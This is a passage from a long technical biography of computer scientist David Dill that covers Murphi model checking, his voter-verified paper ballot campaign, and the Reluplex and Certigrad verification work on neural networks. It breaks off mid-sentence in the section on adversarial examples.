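# David L. Dill on formal verification and trustworthy AI

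## Chips and voting machines, 1987 to 2016: what a proof shows and when other evidence is needed

David L. Dill (born 1957) is a computer scientist who works on formal verification, the use of mathematics, usually by computer, to show that every behaviour of a modelled system meets a stated requirement. He wrote his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University under Edmund Clarke, who co-invented model checking, and joined Stanford University in 1987. In 2016 he became the first holder of its Donald E. Knuth chair. He retired in 2017, according to Stanford University's page *David Dill*, and then spent five years at Meta as a lead researcher on its Libra (later Diem) blockchain project. He has shared the award of his field's main conference, Computer-Aided Verification (CAV), three times: in 2008 with Rajeev Alur for the theory of real-time systems, in 2021 with twenty others for a family of logic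 solvers, and in 2024 with four others for Reluplex, an early method for proving properties of neural networks. He was also involved in the Stanford Center for AI Safety.

Outside the field, he is better known for his campaign, begun in 2003, for voting machines that leave a record voters can check for themselves, whatever tests the machines have passed. This position is consistent with his work building tools to check machines, given what those tools examine.

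### Model, specification and checker

Any verification has three parts: a model, which describes the system in a form a computer can work on; a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do; and a checker, a program that compares the two. In model checking, as Clarke and Kurshan (1996) described it, an engineer supplies a program or circuit description and a list of properties, and the tool either confirms each property or returns a counterexample, a sequence of steps that breaks it.

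A proof therefore covers only what the model describes and what the specification requires. Later verification projects ran into both limits. Researchers proved that seL4, an operating-system kernel, lets information pass between programs only where its security policy allows. Five years later, the Spectre flaw in processors broke this property by leaking information through hardware behaviour outside the model. In CompCert, a compiler with a formal correctness proof, one bug survived because a component's specification required too little, and another because the proof of a helper function relied on a false axiom.

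### Two processors and one memory line

Dill's best-known tool came out of a problem in computer hardware. In a machine with several processors, each processor keeps copies of pieces of memory, called lines, in a fast local store called a cache. If two processors change their copies of the same line at the same time, the copies no longer match and programs produce wrong results. A cache-coherence protocol is the set of messages that prevents this. One of its basic rules is that two processors can never write to the same line at the same time.

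The smallest case has two processors, A and B, and a single line. In one possible design, the memory grants permission to write. When a second processor requests permission, the memory signals the first to stop and immediately grants the new request.

| Step | Event | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A asks for permission to write | no copy | no copy |
| 2 | The memory grants it and the grant arrives | may write | no copy |
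| 3 | B asks for permission to write | may write | no copy |
| 4 | The memory sends A an order to stop and sends B a grant | may write | no copy |
| 5 | B's grant arrives before A's order | may write | may write |

The last row breaks the rule. The fault is easy to fix by making the memory wait for A to confirm that it has stopped. It is harder to find, because a test in which messages always arrive in the order they were sent never reaches the fifth step.

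A model checker proves that a model meets its specification by checking every state the model can reach. In Murphi, the tool that Dill and his students built at Stanford in the 1990s, the user writes a protocol as a set of rules, each with a condition and an action. A state is a snapshot of all the variables, including messages in transit. Starting from the initial state, Murphi applies every rule whose condition holds, tests each new state against the specification, and stores it in a table to avoid exploring it twice. If a state violates the specification, Murphi prints the path that led there. If the search runs out of new states without finding a violation, no reachable state of the model violates the specification.

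The difficulty is the number of states. If a cache can hold a line in three conditions, two caches with one line each have 9 combinations. Four caches with four lines each have 3^16, about 43 million, and sixteen caches with sixteen lines each have roughly 10^122, not counting messages. Researchers call this growth the state-explosion problem. Dill recalled in a 2025 talk, *Ken’s Graduate Career*, that Clarke's first model checker struggled with a few thousand states. The talk was about Ken McMillan, who began his doctorate under Clarke just after Dill finished his own.

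McMillan's answer was symbolic model checking, which handles sets of states as formulas and never lists them one by one. A formula can be short while the set is vast: with 67 on-off variables, the formula "true" stands for about 10^20 states. Write R_i for the set of states reachable in at most i steps, and T(s, s′) for the statement that one step leads from s to s′. The checker computes

$$R_{i+1}(s') = R_i(s') \lor \exists s\,[R_i(s) \land T(s,s')]$$

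until the set stops growing, and then tests whether it contains a forbidden state. The formulas live in binary decision diagrams, or BDDs, a compact graph form that Randal Bryant had devised for circuits. Dill was one of five authors of the 1990 paper that put the method in general form, with "10^20 states" in its title. In the talk he gave McMillan the main credit for it.

The method did not work for the problem Dill was trying to solve, as he recounts in "A Retrospective on Murphi", his chapter in Grumberg and Veith's *25 Years of Model Checking* (2008). A BDD puts all variables in one fixed order, and it grows large when closely related variables are far apart in that order. In a distributed cache protocol, any processor may be in the middle of an exchange with any other, so no order keeps all the related variables close together. The group tried two remedies but never managed to verify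 such a protocol with BDDs. The plain state-by-state search, which the students had written as a stopgap and planned to discard within months, saved the project.

They then made the stopgap much stronger. Swapping two identical processors doesn't affect whether a design is correct, so Murphi could check one state in place of all its rearrangements. Ulrich Stern, one of the students, cut memory use by storing a short numerical signature for each state instead of the state itself. If two states share a signature, the tool skips one and may miss an error that the skipped state leads to. The method therefore lacks strict soundness, the property that whatever a verifier reports as proved is true of the model. But it fits far more states into each megabyte and gives the user a calculated upper bound on the chance of a missed error.

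Dill's group also worked on checking designs without enumerating their states, using SMT solvers. An SMT solver decides whether logical formulas about numbers, arrays and similar objects can be satisfied. Given x > y, y > z and z > x, it determines that no such numbers exist. To verify a design, an engineer uses the solver to look for a case that obeys the model but violates the specification. If none exists, the property holds for everything the formulas describe. Otherwise, the solution is a counterexample. Dill supervised work on several early solvers, including SVC, CVC and STP. He and his colleagues also used this kind of solving in EXE, a testing tool that generates inputs that will crash a program.

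### Finding bugs or certifying designs

Stern and Dill applied Murphi to the Scalable Coherent Interface, an IEEE standard whose authors had published the cache protocol as a C program and had already debugged it by simulation. *Automatic Verification of the SCI Cache Coherence Protocol* reports that Murphi still found missing program segments, uninitialised variables and two flaws in the protocol's logic. In one of the two flaws, a processor began to purge a line from all caches while another began to store to it. The memory served the second request first, and at the eighth step a consistency check in the standard's own code failed.

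Every error turned up in the smallest configuration, with two processors, one cache line each and a single possible data value, after a few thousand states and some minutes of computing. The largest run, with three processors, covered 5.8 million states in 6.4 hours and found no new errors. But a real machine might have hundreds of processors, and Stern and Dill concluded that they could not guarantee the design correct and considered formal verification "only as a debugging tool".

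By then Dill had a general argument for using it that way, which he and John Rushby of the research institute SRI published in *Acceptance of Formal Methods* (1996). They asked why verification had caught on among chip designers but not programmers, and answered that companies adopted formal tools where the tools saved time and money. Validating a new microprocessor took about as many people as designing it, and a division error in Intel's Pentium had just cost the company over $400 million. A tool that "simply blesses a design at the end of a laborious process" impressed engineers much less than one that found a bug.

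In the same article, they defend scaled-down models. A checker can completely search a protocol with four processors, one cache line and two data values, whereas simulation covers only a tiny sample of the full-size system's behaviour. Both methods miss bugs, but they miss different ones, which is what matters commercially. In 1998 Dill gave a two-page paper for a design conference the title *What's Between Simulation and Formal Verification?* Ten years later, in the retrospective, his first lesson from Murphi was that hunting for bugs is more rewarding than proving correctness. He wrote that finding a bug is usually easier and has more effect on designers, who assume that their system works. Some people do not believe proofs, he added, while a bug is "explainable and demonstrable".

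The SCI project illustrates a further reason, although Stern and Dill did not put it this way. Mistakes in the model or the specification tend to come to light when the tool reports an error, because the error can be checked against the real design. When Murphi printed a trace, Stern and Dill could follow it through the standard's C program to see whether the fault lay in the protocol or in their own model, and sometimes it was in the model. When a condition in their specification flagged a legal state, they relaxed the condition. A run without errors prompts no such check, so these mistakes tend to stay hidden. Such a run would also have established less than it seemed to, because their conditions were, by their own account, not sufficient for cache coherence.

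Proof is still useful, and Dill did not claim otherwise. Dill and Rushby counted the verification of an avionics processor's microcode by theorem proving among their success stories. Murphi could sometimes verify more than a scaled-down model. For some kinds of data, the number of states stopped growing as the model got larger, so one finite search covered systems of every size. In his chapter for Grumberg and Veith, Clarke wrote that it is impossible to overestimate the importance of counterexamples, and that some people use model checking only to find them. The weakness of bug hunting is that it does not show how many bugs remain. A chip company can accept this as long as each bug found saves it money.

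Dill, who invented Murphi, estimates from talks with design teams that almost every major maker of shared-memory multiprocessors used it at some point. *Formal Methodology Validates Cache-Coherence Protocol* (Electronic Design, 2009) provides some outside support, reporting that engineers at Sun Microsystems began with Murphi when they set out to verify a complex protocol for a high-performance processor.

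### Why Dill asked for a paper record

The disputed US presidential election of 2000 led counties to look for new voting equipment. Many considered direct-recording electronic machines, or DREs, which usually have touch screens, store votes in memory and keep no paper ballot. When Santa Clara County in California wanted to buy some, Dill led the opposition. He and his allies asked for a paper record that each voter approves before casting the ballot. Saltman (2003), in a study of whether such machines can be audited, traced this demand to the computer scientist Rebecca Mercuri.

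In January 2003 Dill wrote a statement for others to sign, Verified Voting's *Resolution on Electronic Voting*. It opposes buying or using any voting machine without a "voter-verifiable audit trail", meaning a permanent record of each vote that the voter can check before submitting it and that is difficult or impossible to alter afterwards. An early report, Government Technology's *Computerized Voting Systems Pose Unacceptable Risks*, counted 88 computer scientists and technologists among the signers, and thousands of people endorsed it later. The definition does not mention paper, although in practice the requirement meant paper. Dill told an interviewer, in MIT Technology Review's *Valid Voting?*, that he and his helpers had looked for the most general requirement they thought would work.

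Dill knew how to check software, but he did not simply ask for better-checked voting software. The reason starts with the secret ballot. A bank customer who finds a wrong entry on a statement can complain, and the bank can trace the transaction. An election has to cut the link between voter and vote, so once the voter has left the booth, nobody can ask whether the stored vote is right. *Voting and Technology* (Dill, Schneier and Simons, 2003) therefore defined accuracy as how well the whole process maps what the voter intended to the vote that is counted. Counting correctly is not enough, because if a machine shows one name on the screen and stores another, a recount of its memory will repeat the error. The voter is the only person who could catch the error, and would have to do so before casting the vote.

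The Resolution lists programming mistakes, equipment malfunction and malicious tampering as possible causes of error. The kind of verification Dill practised is aimed at programming mistakes, and most models leave out broken equipment. Tampering is a different problem because chip designers want their bugs found, while an insider who writes, installs or maintains voting software may want to keep a flaw hidden. The insider can make the program behave properly on every day except election day, so tests before the election will find nothing wrong.

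The last question is which program is running. Even if a vendor went further than any chip company and proved its vote-recording program correct, the proof would cover only the source code. The machine's behavior in an election also depends on the compiler, the copy that a technician loaded, the hardware, and everyone who has had access to the machine since. Officials can have the machine display which software it is running, but that same software produces the display.

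A paper record avoids all three difficulties. The voter reads it while the vote is still private and can be corrected, no program can change it afterwards, and people can count it by hand. Dill may have favored paper records because he knew the limits of proofs, but this is an inference. He did list twenty years of research in formal verification among his credentials when he argued for them in a slide talk, *Openness & Security*.

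His stated reasons were political as much as technical. He wrote in those slides that democracy depends on everyone, above all the losers, accepting the result. In a 2004 lecture, *The Battle for Accountable Voting Systems*, he added that accurate elections are not enough, because "We have to know that they are accurate." He said every critical part of the process should be open to public view or independent checking, preferably both. In April 2005 he took the argument to the Commission on Federal Election Reform, chaired by Jimmy Carter and James Baker, and two months later to the US Senate.

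### Objections and replies

In *Senate Rules Committee Testimony of David Dill*, Dill (2005) told the senators that the debate over paperless machines should be about transparency, by which he meant the ability to make independent checks, rather than about whether fraud had occurred or would occur. Defenders of the machines could point out that nobody had shown a stolen election, but Dill's position moves the burden of proof to whoever runs the election. His reasoning is sound, because when a machine leaves nothing to compare its totals with, a lack of detected fraud is weak evidence that there was none.

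Vendors and officials could also answer that the machines had passed certification and that known faults had been repaired. In the MIT Technology Review interview, Dill said that regulations, the testing laboratory and accuracy tests were "not solving the problem", and he cited major weaknesses in Diebold's machines. A Diebold spokesman replied that the company's machines in Georgia and Maryland used updated source code, different from the code posted on the Web. That may well have been true, but a voter in Georgia could not confirm it, and the updated code would still have left no independent record of the votes.

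Cost was a more practical worry. Alaska's Division of Elections estimated in a February paper for the Alaska Legislature (2004) that printers would cost $500 to $1,000 apiece. At the upper price, printers for one touch-screen machine in each of 441 precincts would cost $441,000, plus $1,800 for thermal paper. This was a modest expense for Alaska, because federal money would cover the first outlay and the state would then pay about $1,800 a year for paper. A state that filled its polling places with touch screens would pay proportionately more.

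The strongest objection was that paper alone does not secure an election. An article in OpEdNews (2006) compared the voting computer to a delivery vehicle and the audit to an inspection of the goods on arrival, and argued that paper trails were not enough to assure a correct result. This is right as far as it goes. A voter who ignores the printout has verified nothing, and paper ballots are no check on the computer unless someone examines them. Verified Voting, the organisation Dill founded, came to press for risk-limiting audits as well, which paper ballots make possible. In such an audit, officials draw random paper ballots and compare them with the reported result until they have strong evidence for the reported winner. If they never get it, they count all the paper ballots by hand.

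In chip verification, a proof is evidence about a design. It holds for every run of the model, so it applies to every manufactured copy of the chip that matches the model. A paper record is evidence about the outcome of a single race. It can show that the announced winner did win, even if the software was full of errors or someone had tampered with it, but it gives no assurance about the next election on the same machines. Officials have to collect the paper and draw a new sample each time.

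## Aircraft collision avoidance, from 2017: proving properties of a neural network

Engineers write a cache protocol as rules, which Murphi can follow one state at a time. A neural network instead computes its output from thousands of numerical weights, which a training program adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. An engineer who reads the weights learns almost nothing about what the network will do. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a method for proving properties of such networks. Dill, Kyle Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer were the other authors, and all five worked at Stanford. They shared the CAV award in 2024 for applying verification to "real-world deep neural networks".

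The networks came from work on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system takes in the distance, direction, heading and speed of a nearby aircraft, called the intruder. It advises its own aircraft, the ownship, to turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees a second, or to carry on because it is "clear of conflict". The designers calculated the advice in advance and stored it in a table of over 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified avionics hardware. Julian, Kochenderfer and others explored neural networks as a replacement for the table. The prototype that the Stanford team checked had 45 networks, one for each combination of the previous advice and the time left before the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Together they used less than 3 megabytes.

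Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues argued that no such test could rule out faults in the networks. A network accepts any combination of input values in a continuous range, but its training covers only a finite sample of them. Engineers rely on it to generalise to the rest, and other researchers had already found networks whose outputs changed after a slight change to the input. A map of the network's advice drawn from sample points can look regular even if the network gives bad advice somewhere between two of those points.

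### Why ReLUs make proof hard

Each ACAS Xu network contains 300 ReLUs, functions that return their input if it is positive (active) and zero otherwise (inactive). If an engineer knew which ReLUs were active, the network would reduce to linear equations, and standard software could quickly answer questions about it. But 300 ReLUs have up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, combinations of active and inactive.

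Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete. It belongs to the class NP because anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly, by running the network on it. To show that it is as hard as anything in that class, they translated a known hard problem, 3-SAT, into networks. A 3-SAT puzzle asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "p or q or r". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can compute a clause:

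$$1 - \max(0,\; 1 - (p+q+r))$$

The result is 1 if at least one of the three is true and 0 if none is. If the network adds up the results for n clauses, the puzzle has a solution exactly when the sum can reach n. (Further ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A verifier that handled every ReLU network in polynomial time could therefore be used to solve every problem in NP in polynomial time, which no known method can do. The theorem is about the worst case and doesn't establish how hard a particular network is to verify.

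### How Reluplex works

Reluplex (short for "ReLU with simplex"), like the SMT solvers Dill had worked on earlier, searches for a counterexample, in this case an input in the permitted range whose output breaks the requirement. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for linear constraints. Simplex keeps a set of equations and, for each variable, a current value and a lower and an upper bound. When a value is out of bounds, simplex moves it back and adjusts other variables to keep the equations true. If no other variable has room to move, the constraints have no solution.

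Reluplex adds the ReLUs in this way:

1. It splits each ReLU into two variables, one for what goes in and one for what comes out, and lets them disagree for the time being.
2. It uses simplex moves to bring all values within their bounds.
3. It picks a ReLU whose output doesn't match its input and changes one of the two to fit. This may push other values out of bounds, in which case it goes back to step 2.
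4. If it has had to repair the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into one case where that ReLU is active and another where it is inactive, and works on each.

The search ends with a counterexample when the values satisfy every constraint, or with a proof when every case has ended in a contradiction. Along the way, Reluplex uses the equations to tighten the bounds. If the new bounds show that a ReLU's input can never be positive, that ReLU is inactive and needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, the team often saw tighter bounds settle the remaining ReLUs after splitting on about 10% of them.

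The paper's small example has one input x and two ReLUs. Call the value going into one of them a and the value coming out A, and for the other use b and B. The equations are

$$a = x, \qquad b = -x, \qquad y = A - B$$

so the output y is ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which always equals x. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and the question is whether y can be 0.5 or more. Reluplex starts with every value at zero and repairs one fault after another.

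| Step | x | a | A | b | B | y | Remaining fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | y is not A − B |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A is not ReLU(a) |
| 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a is not x |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | b is not −x |
| 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | none |

The answer is yes, for instance at x = 0.5, and Reluplex never had to split.

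The bounds alone prove, again without a split, that no permitted input makes y −0.5 or less. Since x is at least 0, b = −x is at most 0, so the ReLU it feeds is inactive and B = 0. A is the output of a ReLU, so it can't be negative. Hence y = A − B is at least 0. The proof depends on the permitted range of x. If x could go down to −1, then x = −0.5 would be a counterexample.

### Results on the ACAS Xu networks

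The team first compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on eight simple problems about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours. Z3 and CVC4, a descendant of the CVC solver from Dill's group, solved none. Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out whenever it had to split cases. Reluplex solved all eight, seven of them in under ten seconds each and one in 93 seconds. All eight problems had solutions, so the comparison tested the solvers on finding an input and gives little evidence of how well they prove that none exists. Reluplex also had a speed advantage over the SMT solvers because it used rounded arithmetic, while they calculated exactly.

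The main experiment tested ten requirements. In the networks' scoring, the advice with the lowest score is the best.

| Requirement | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 timed out | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 proved, 35 counterexamples | 23 |
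| 3. Intruder just ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 7.8 |
| 4. Intruder just ahead, moving away more slowly than the ownship: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | all proved | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | – |
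| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | counterexample | 11 |
| 9. Intruder nearby after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | proved | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away, in a different region from 6: "clear of conflict" | 1 | proved | 5.5 |

Requirement 3 is that the network never advises the ownship to carry on when another aircraft is coming straight at it from close range. Requirement 5 is that the network advises a hard right turn when an aircraft closes in from the left. Each requirement has exact numerical limits. In requirement 3, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost dead ahead, and both aircraft fly at more than 950 feet a second.

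Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof. The 41 proofs of requirement 1 took about 1.5 million case splits in total, a tiny fraction of the theoretical worst case. Katz and colleagues also tested whether small changes to the inputs could alter the advice. At three of five sample points, they proved that no change up to the largest size they tried could.

The counterexample for requirement 8 showed that a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had also found this discrepancy, and the team planned to retrain the network. For requirement 2, the team decided that the networks' behaviour was acceptable and the requirement was too strict, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. The reported error had led them to a fault in the specification, as had also happened with Murphi and the SCI protocol.

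### Rounding errors

Computers store most non-integer numbers to a limited precision and round after each operation. Reluplex may perform millions of such operations on one query. Katz and colleagues measured the accumulated rounding error every 5,000 pivots (the steps in which simplex rewrites its equations) and rebuilt the equations if it exceeded one millionth. They wrote that this raised their confidence in the results but did not guarantee soundness.

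*Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018) found that Reluplex had reported false counterexamples on two of the networks tested for requirement 2, which would leave 33 real failures out of 35. *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks* (2018) confirms the two errors and attributes them to a rounding bug. Anyone can expose a false counterexample by running the network on the reported input, but a false proof supplies no input to check.

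Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that false proofs happen too. They tested a different verifier, MIPVerify, on networks that classify images. They dimmed an image until MIPVerify could only just prove that no small alteration would change its classification. Then they took the altered image closest to being misclassified and adjusted its pixels by about two parts in ten million, keeping the adjustments that brought it closer. In 82 of 320 cases, this produced a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out. The cases came from 64 images, each tested with five standard ways of computing the same network, which round differently.

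Jia and Rinard attacked a different verifier from Reluplex, using images they had deliberately pushed to the edge of what it would accept. If a requirement holds by a wide margin, a rounding error will probably not overturn it. But when Reluplex reports that no counterexample exists, it does not give the margin, and Jia and Rinard warn that a guessed safety margin guarantees nothing, since a network can amplify small errors. Their finding therefore weakens the 130 proofs but does not show that any is false.

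Verification researchers have several ways to deal with rounding errors. Wang and colleagues round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range always contains the true one. Their tool was also faster than Reluplex and finished checking requirement 7, on which Reluplex had timed out. Katz and colleagues planned to have the verifier write out its proofs for a separate program to check. The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, and if it calculates exactly, it will reject a step that depends on a rounding error.

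None of this accounts for how the aircraft's own computer rounds. The proofs describe a network that computes with exact real numbers, and the program on board is slightly different. Jia and Rinard suggest either stating which implementations a verification result covers, or building networks with numbers coarse enough that the verifier and the implementation compute exactly the same thing.

### Correct advice and near-collisions

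Each of the ten requirements concerns a single piece of advice, but ACAS Xu is meant to keep aircraft apart over a whole encounter. That is a closed-loop property, which depends on the networks, the aircraft's motion and the advice that follows a second later. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to prove this property for the same family of 45 networks. To make the task easier, they assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows all advice exactly and at once.

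They worked backwards from near mid-air collisions, defined as positions in which the aircraft are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet apart. From every such position, they calculated where the aircraft could have been a second earlier, then a second before that. At each step they rounded the positions, speeds and headings to a grid and ran the networks on the grid points to see which advice led towards the collision. If a chain of steps reached back to the system's maximum range of 60,760 feet, they replayed that encounter on the original networks without the rounding.

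The search usually found a real near-collision in under a minute. In one encounter, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path, and the networks' advice turned it back into that path. In another, the advice switched from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the network's input for the angle to the intruder jumped from −180 to 180 degrees.

These encounters don't contradict the proofs of 2017. Requirement 3, for example, covers aircraft that approach each other at 1,940 feet a second or more from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet in less than a second. If they are at the same altitude, no turn of 3 degrees a second can keep them 500 feet apart. The proof that the network never advises the ownship to carry on can be correct even though the advice comes too late. Safety depends on the advice in the half-minute before, which requirement 3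 doesn't constrain. Katz and colleagues knew of this gap and wrote that it would be interesting to verify that following the networks' advice avoids collisions.

A defender of the prototype could add that aviation has long judged these systems by how much they reduce risk, and that a large reduction is compatible with near-collisions in odd circumstances. But a system can lower the total number of collisions and still cause some that would not have happened without it, as the encounter with the ownship turning back shows. For comparison, Bak and Tran ran random simulations with the aircraft at the same altitude and found an average of 17 near-collisions per 1.5 million encounters, typically between a very slow ownship and a fast intruder. The simulations missed whole regions. In 150 million same-altitude runs, no near-collision involved an ownship faster than 452 feet a second, while the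 backward search found one at 882.

Advocates of verification see verifying the closed loop as the remedy, and Bak and Tran showed that this is possible. When they restricted the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet a second, they proved in 32 minutes that the system was safe under their assumptions. The proof applies to the version that rounds its inputs to the grid, so a manufacturer would have to fly that version to benefit from it. That version behaves like the kind of large lookup table the networks were meant to replace, but it still needs only the networks' few megabytes of memory. At 964 feet a second, just outside the proved range, Bak and Tran found another near-collision with the original networks.

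### What aviation regulators ask for

In conventional avionics software, each piece of code must be traceable to a written requirement, but nobody can trace a trained weight to one. On its *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning, the US Federal Aviation Administration accepts that assurance for systems that learn "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance". According to Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, the agency prefers to proceed step by step from concrete uses. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), recommends new standards for AI. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor checks the learned component in flight and a backup takes over if the component behaves incorrectly.

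The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for learned components, called ARP6983 in America and ED-324 in Europe. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their presentation to the FAA, describes a draft that covers only components that are trained in advance on labelled examples and do not keep learning in service. It also excludes functions at assurance levels A and B, the two strictest. The draft sets objectives for data, development and performance, and treats safety in machine learning as "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". The presentation does not mention formal proof. The committee had aimed to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives a target of 31 December 2026.

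In November 2025 EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics. Comments closed in March 2026, and by September the agency had not published its responses (Ryan, 2026, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*). A planned second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

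EASA sets objectives for developers, but regulators offer no guidelines on which tools and methods to use to meet them, according to *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026). Developers may therefore submit a formal proof as evidence, but they don't have to. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* found that formal methods can help meet some of the agency's objectives, including stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. The project's demonstration used a network that estimates the remaining life of an aircraft's mechanical bearings for maintenance crews on the ground.

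## Specifications and learned systems, 2017 to 2023: correct code, robust outputs and a research centre

The ACAS Xu networks were unusually easy to specify because their designers had already calculated good advice and stored it in a table, and every input was a quantity with a clear meaning, such as a distance in feet. Most developers train a network because they have no such table. For example, nobody has written an exact rule that separates pictures of a handwritten 7 from pictures of a 1, so developers use thousands of labelled pictures to train a network. It is then unclear what "correct" could mean for the network, beyond agreement with the labels.

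Anyone who wants to verify such a network must specify something else exactly. Dill and his co-authors tried to specify the program that trains the network and the network's response to small changes in its input. In his later work on financial software, by contrast, the engineers could write down nearly everything they wanted the software to do.

### Proving the training code correct

A training program scores the network's errors with a number called the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which is how much the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. Mistakes in the gradient code are hard to notice because noisy data or a badly chosen model can also produce poor results. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) mention a fault in Theano, an established machine-learning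 library, that made one model's loss diverge during training. The Theano team had to run experiments and compare other systems before agreeing that it was probably a bug, and had not found the cause when the paper appeared.

Selsam and colleagues wrote their training code in Lean, a proof assistant, which is software that checks step by step the proofs that people or AI systems write in it. The developer writes the program, a theorem that defines what it means for the program to be correct, and a proof of the theorem. If an error in the program makes the theorem false, the developer cannot complete the proof.

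Their introductory example is the softplus function, log(1 + e^x), a smooth approximation of the ReLU. A programmer might mistakenly enter its gradient as 1/(1 + e^x) instead of e^x/(1 + e^x).

| x | Programmer's formula | Correct gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| π | 0.04 | 0.96 |

A test at x = 0 passes. In Lean, the programmer has to prove that the formula is right for every x. After applying the standard rules for gradients, Lean displays what remains to be proved:

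$$\frac{1}{1+e^x} = \frac{e^x}{1+e^x}$$

This is false everywhere except at 0, so the proof stops. The right-hand side is also the formula the programmer should have used.

A second test point would have caught this error too. Tests are less dependable in programs that use random numbers, because every run gives a different answer and a mistake may only shift the average. Training can also hide a mistake. The wrong softplus gradient is always positive, like the correct one, so training would often still move the network's weights in the right direction. The network might learn somewhat badly, and its developers might blame the data.

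The system they built, Certigrad, trains models whose calculations include random draws. The loss of such a model is an average over all possible draws. Certigrad makes one draw at a time and calculates a gradient from it. Its main theorem is that these sampled gradients are unbiased, meaning that on average they equal the gradient of the true loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{bprop}(g,\theta,X)\right] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{cost}(g,X)\right]$$

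Here g is the model's network of calculations, θ is the set of its adjustable weights, X is the set of values that one run produces, bprop is Certigrad's gradient procedure, and cost is the sum of the final values.

When Selsam and colleagues tried to prove this equation, they found that it doesn't hold for every model. They had to add conditions, such as that certain functions are differentiable whatever the random draws are. When they wrote a faster version of the procedure, the proof exposed two more mistakes, one conceptual and one syntactic. They then trained a model on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Its loss fell at the same rate as under Google's TensorFlow, and each pass through the data took only 7% longer.

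The proof depends on several things that Lean did not check. Selsam and colleagues assumed standard mathematical facts as axioms, and one false axiom is enough to make any statement provable. If x/x = 1 held even for x = 0, then

$$0 = 0 \cdot 1 = 0 \cdot \frac{0}{0} = \frac{0 \cdot 0}{0} = \frac{0}{0} = 1.$$

They deliberately left some conditions out of their first draft of the axioms to save work, and later repaired the axioms without having to change the program. The proof does not cover Eigen, the outside library that runs the matrix calculations. The theorem is also about real numbers of unlimited precision, while the running program rounds. Selsam and colleagues acknowledged that this "technically invalidates the specification", but considered rounding errors well understood and separate from the mistakes they were looking for.

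Even without these gaps, the theorem would guarantee only that each calculated gradient is correct on average for the developer's chosen loss and data, not that the trained model behaves as intended. If someone had swapped left and right throughout the table used to train the ACAS Xu networks, a training program with Certigrad's guarantee would still satisfy its specification, but it would produce a network that turns towards the intruder. The theorem also doesn't imply that training will reach a low loss, or that a network with a low loss will perform well on new inputs. Selsam and colleagues claimed only to remove implementation errors, which still helps a developer with a faulty model by ruling out one explanation.

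They also admitted that the method added substantially to their workload, partly because they had to build the mathematical libraries from scratch. AI has since greatly reduced the work of producing such proofs. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, reported that AI systems wrote formally verified code in 82% of attempts in Dafny, a language designed for verification, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. These systems start from a specification, so someone must still decide what to specify.

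### Proving that small changes don't matter

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network misclassifies it. By 2018 researchers had proposed many defences, and others had broken most of them soon afterwards. Seven of the defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, proved vulnerable. When known attacks fail against a network, a better attack may still succeed. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz, Barrett and Dill (2017) therefore used verification to find the smallest alteration that any attack could exploit.

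Pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. Their main measure of an alteration is the largest change to any single pixel. For an image x, a wrong label t and a distance δ, the specification is:

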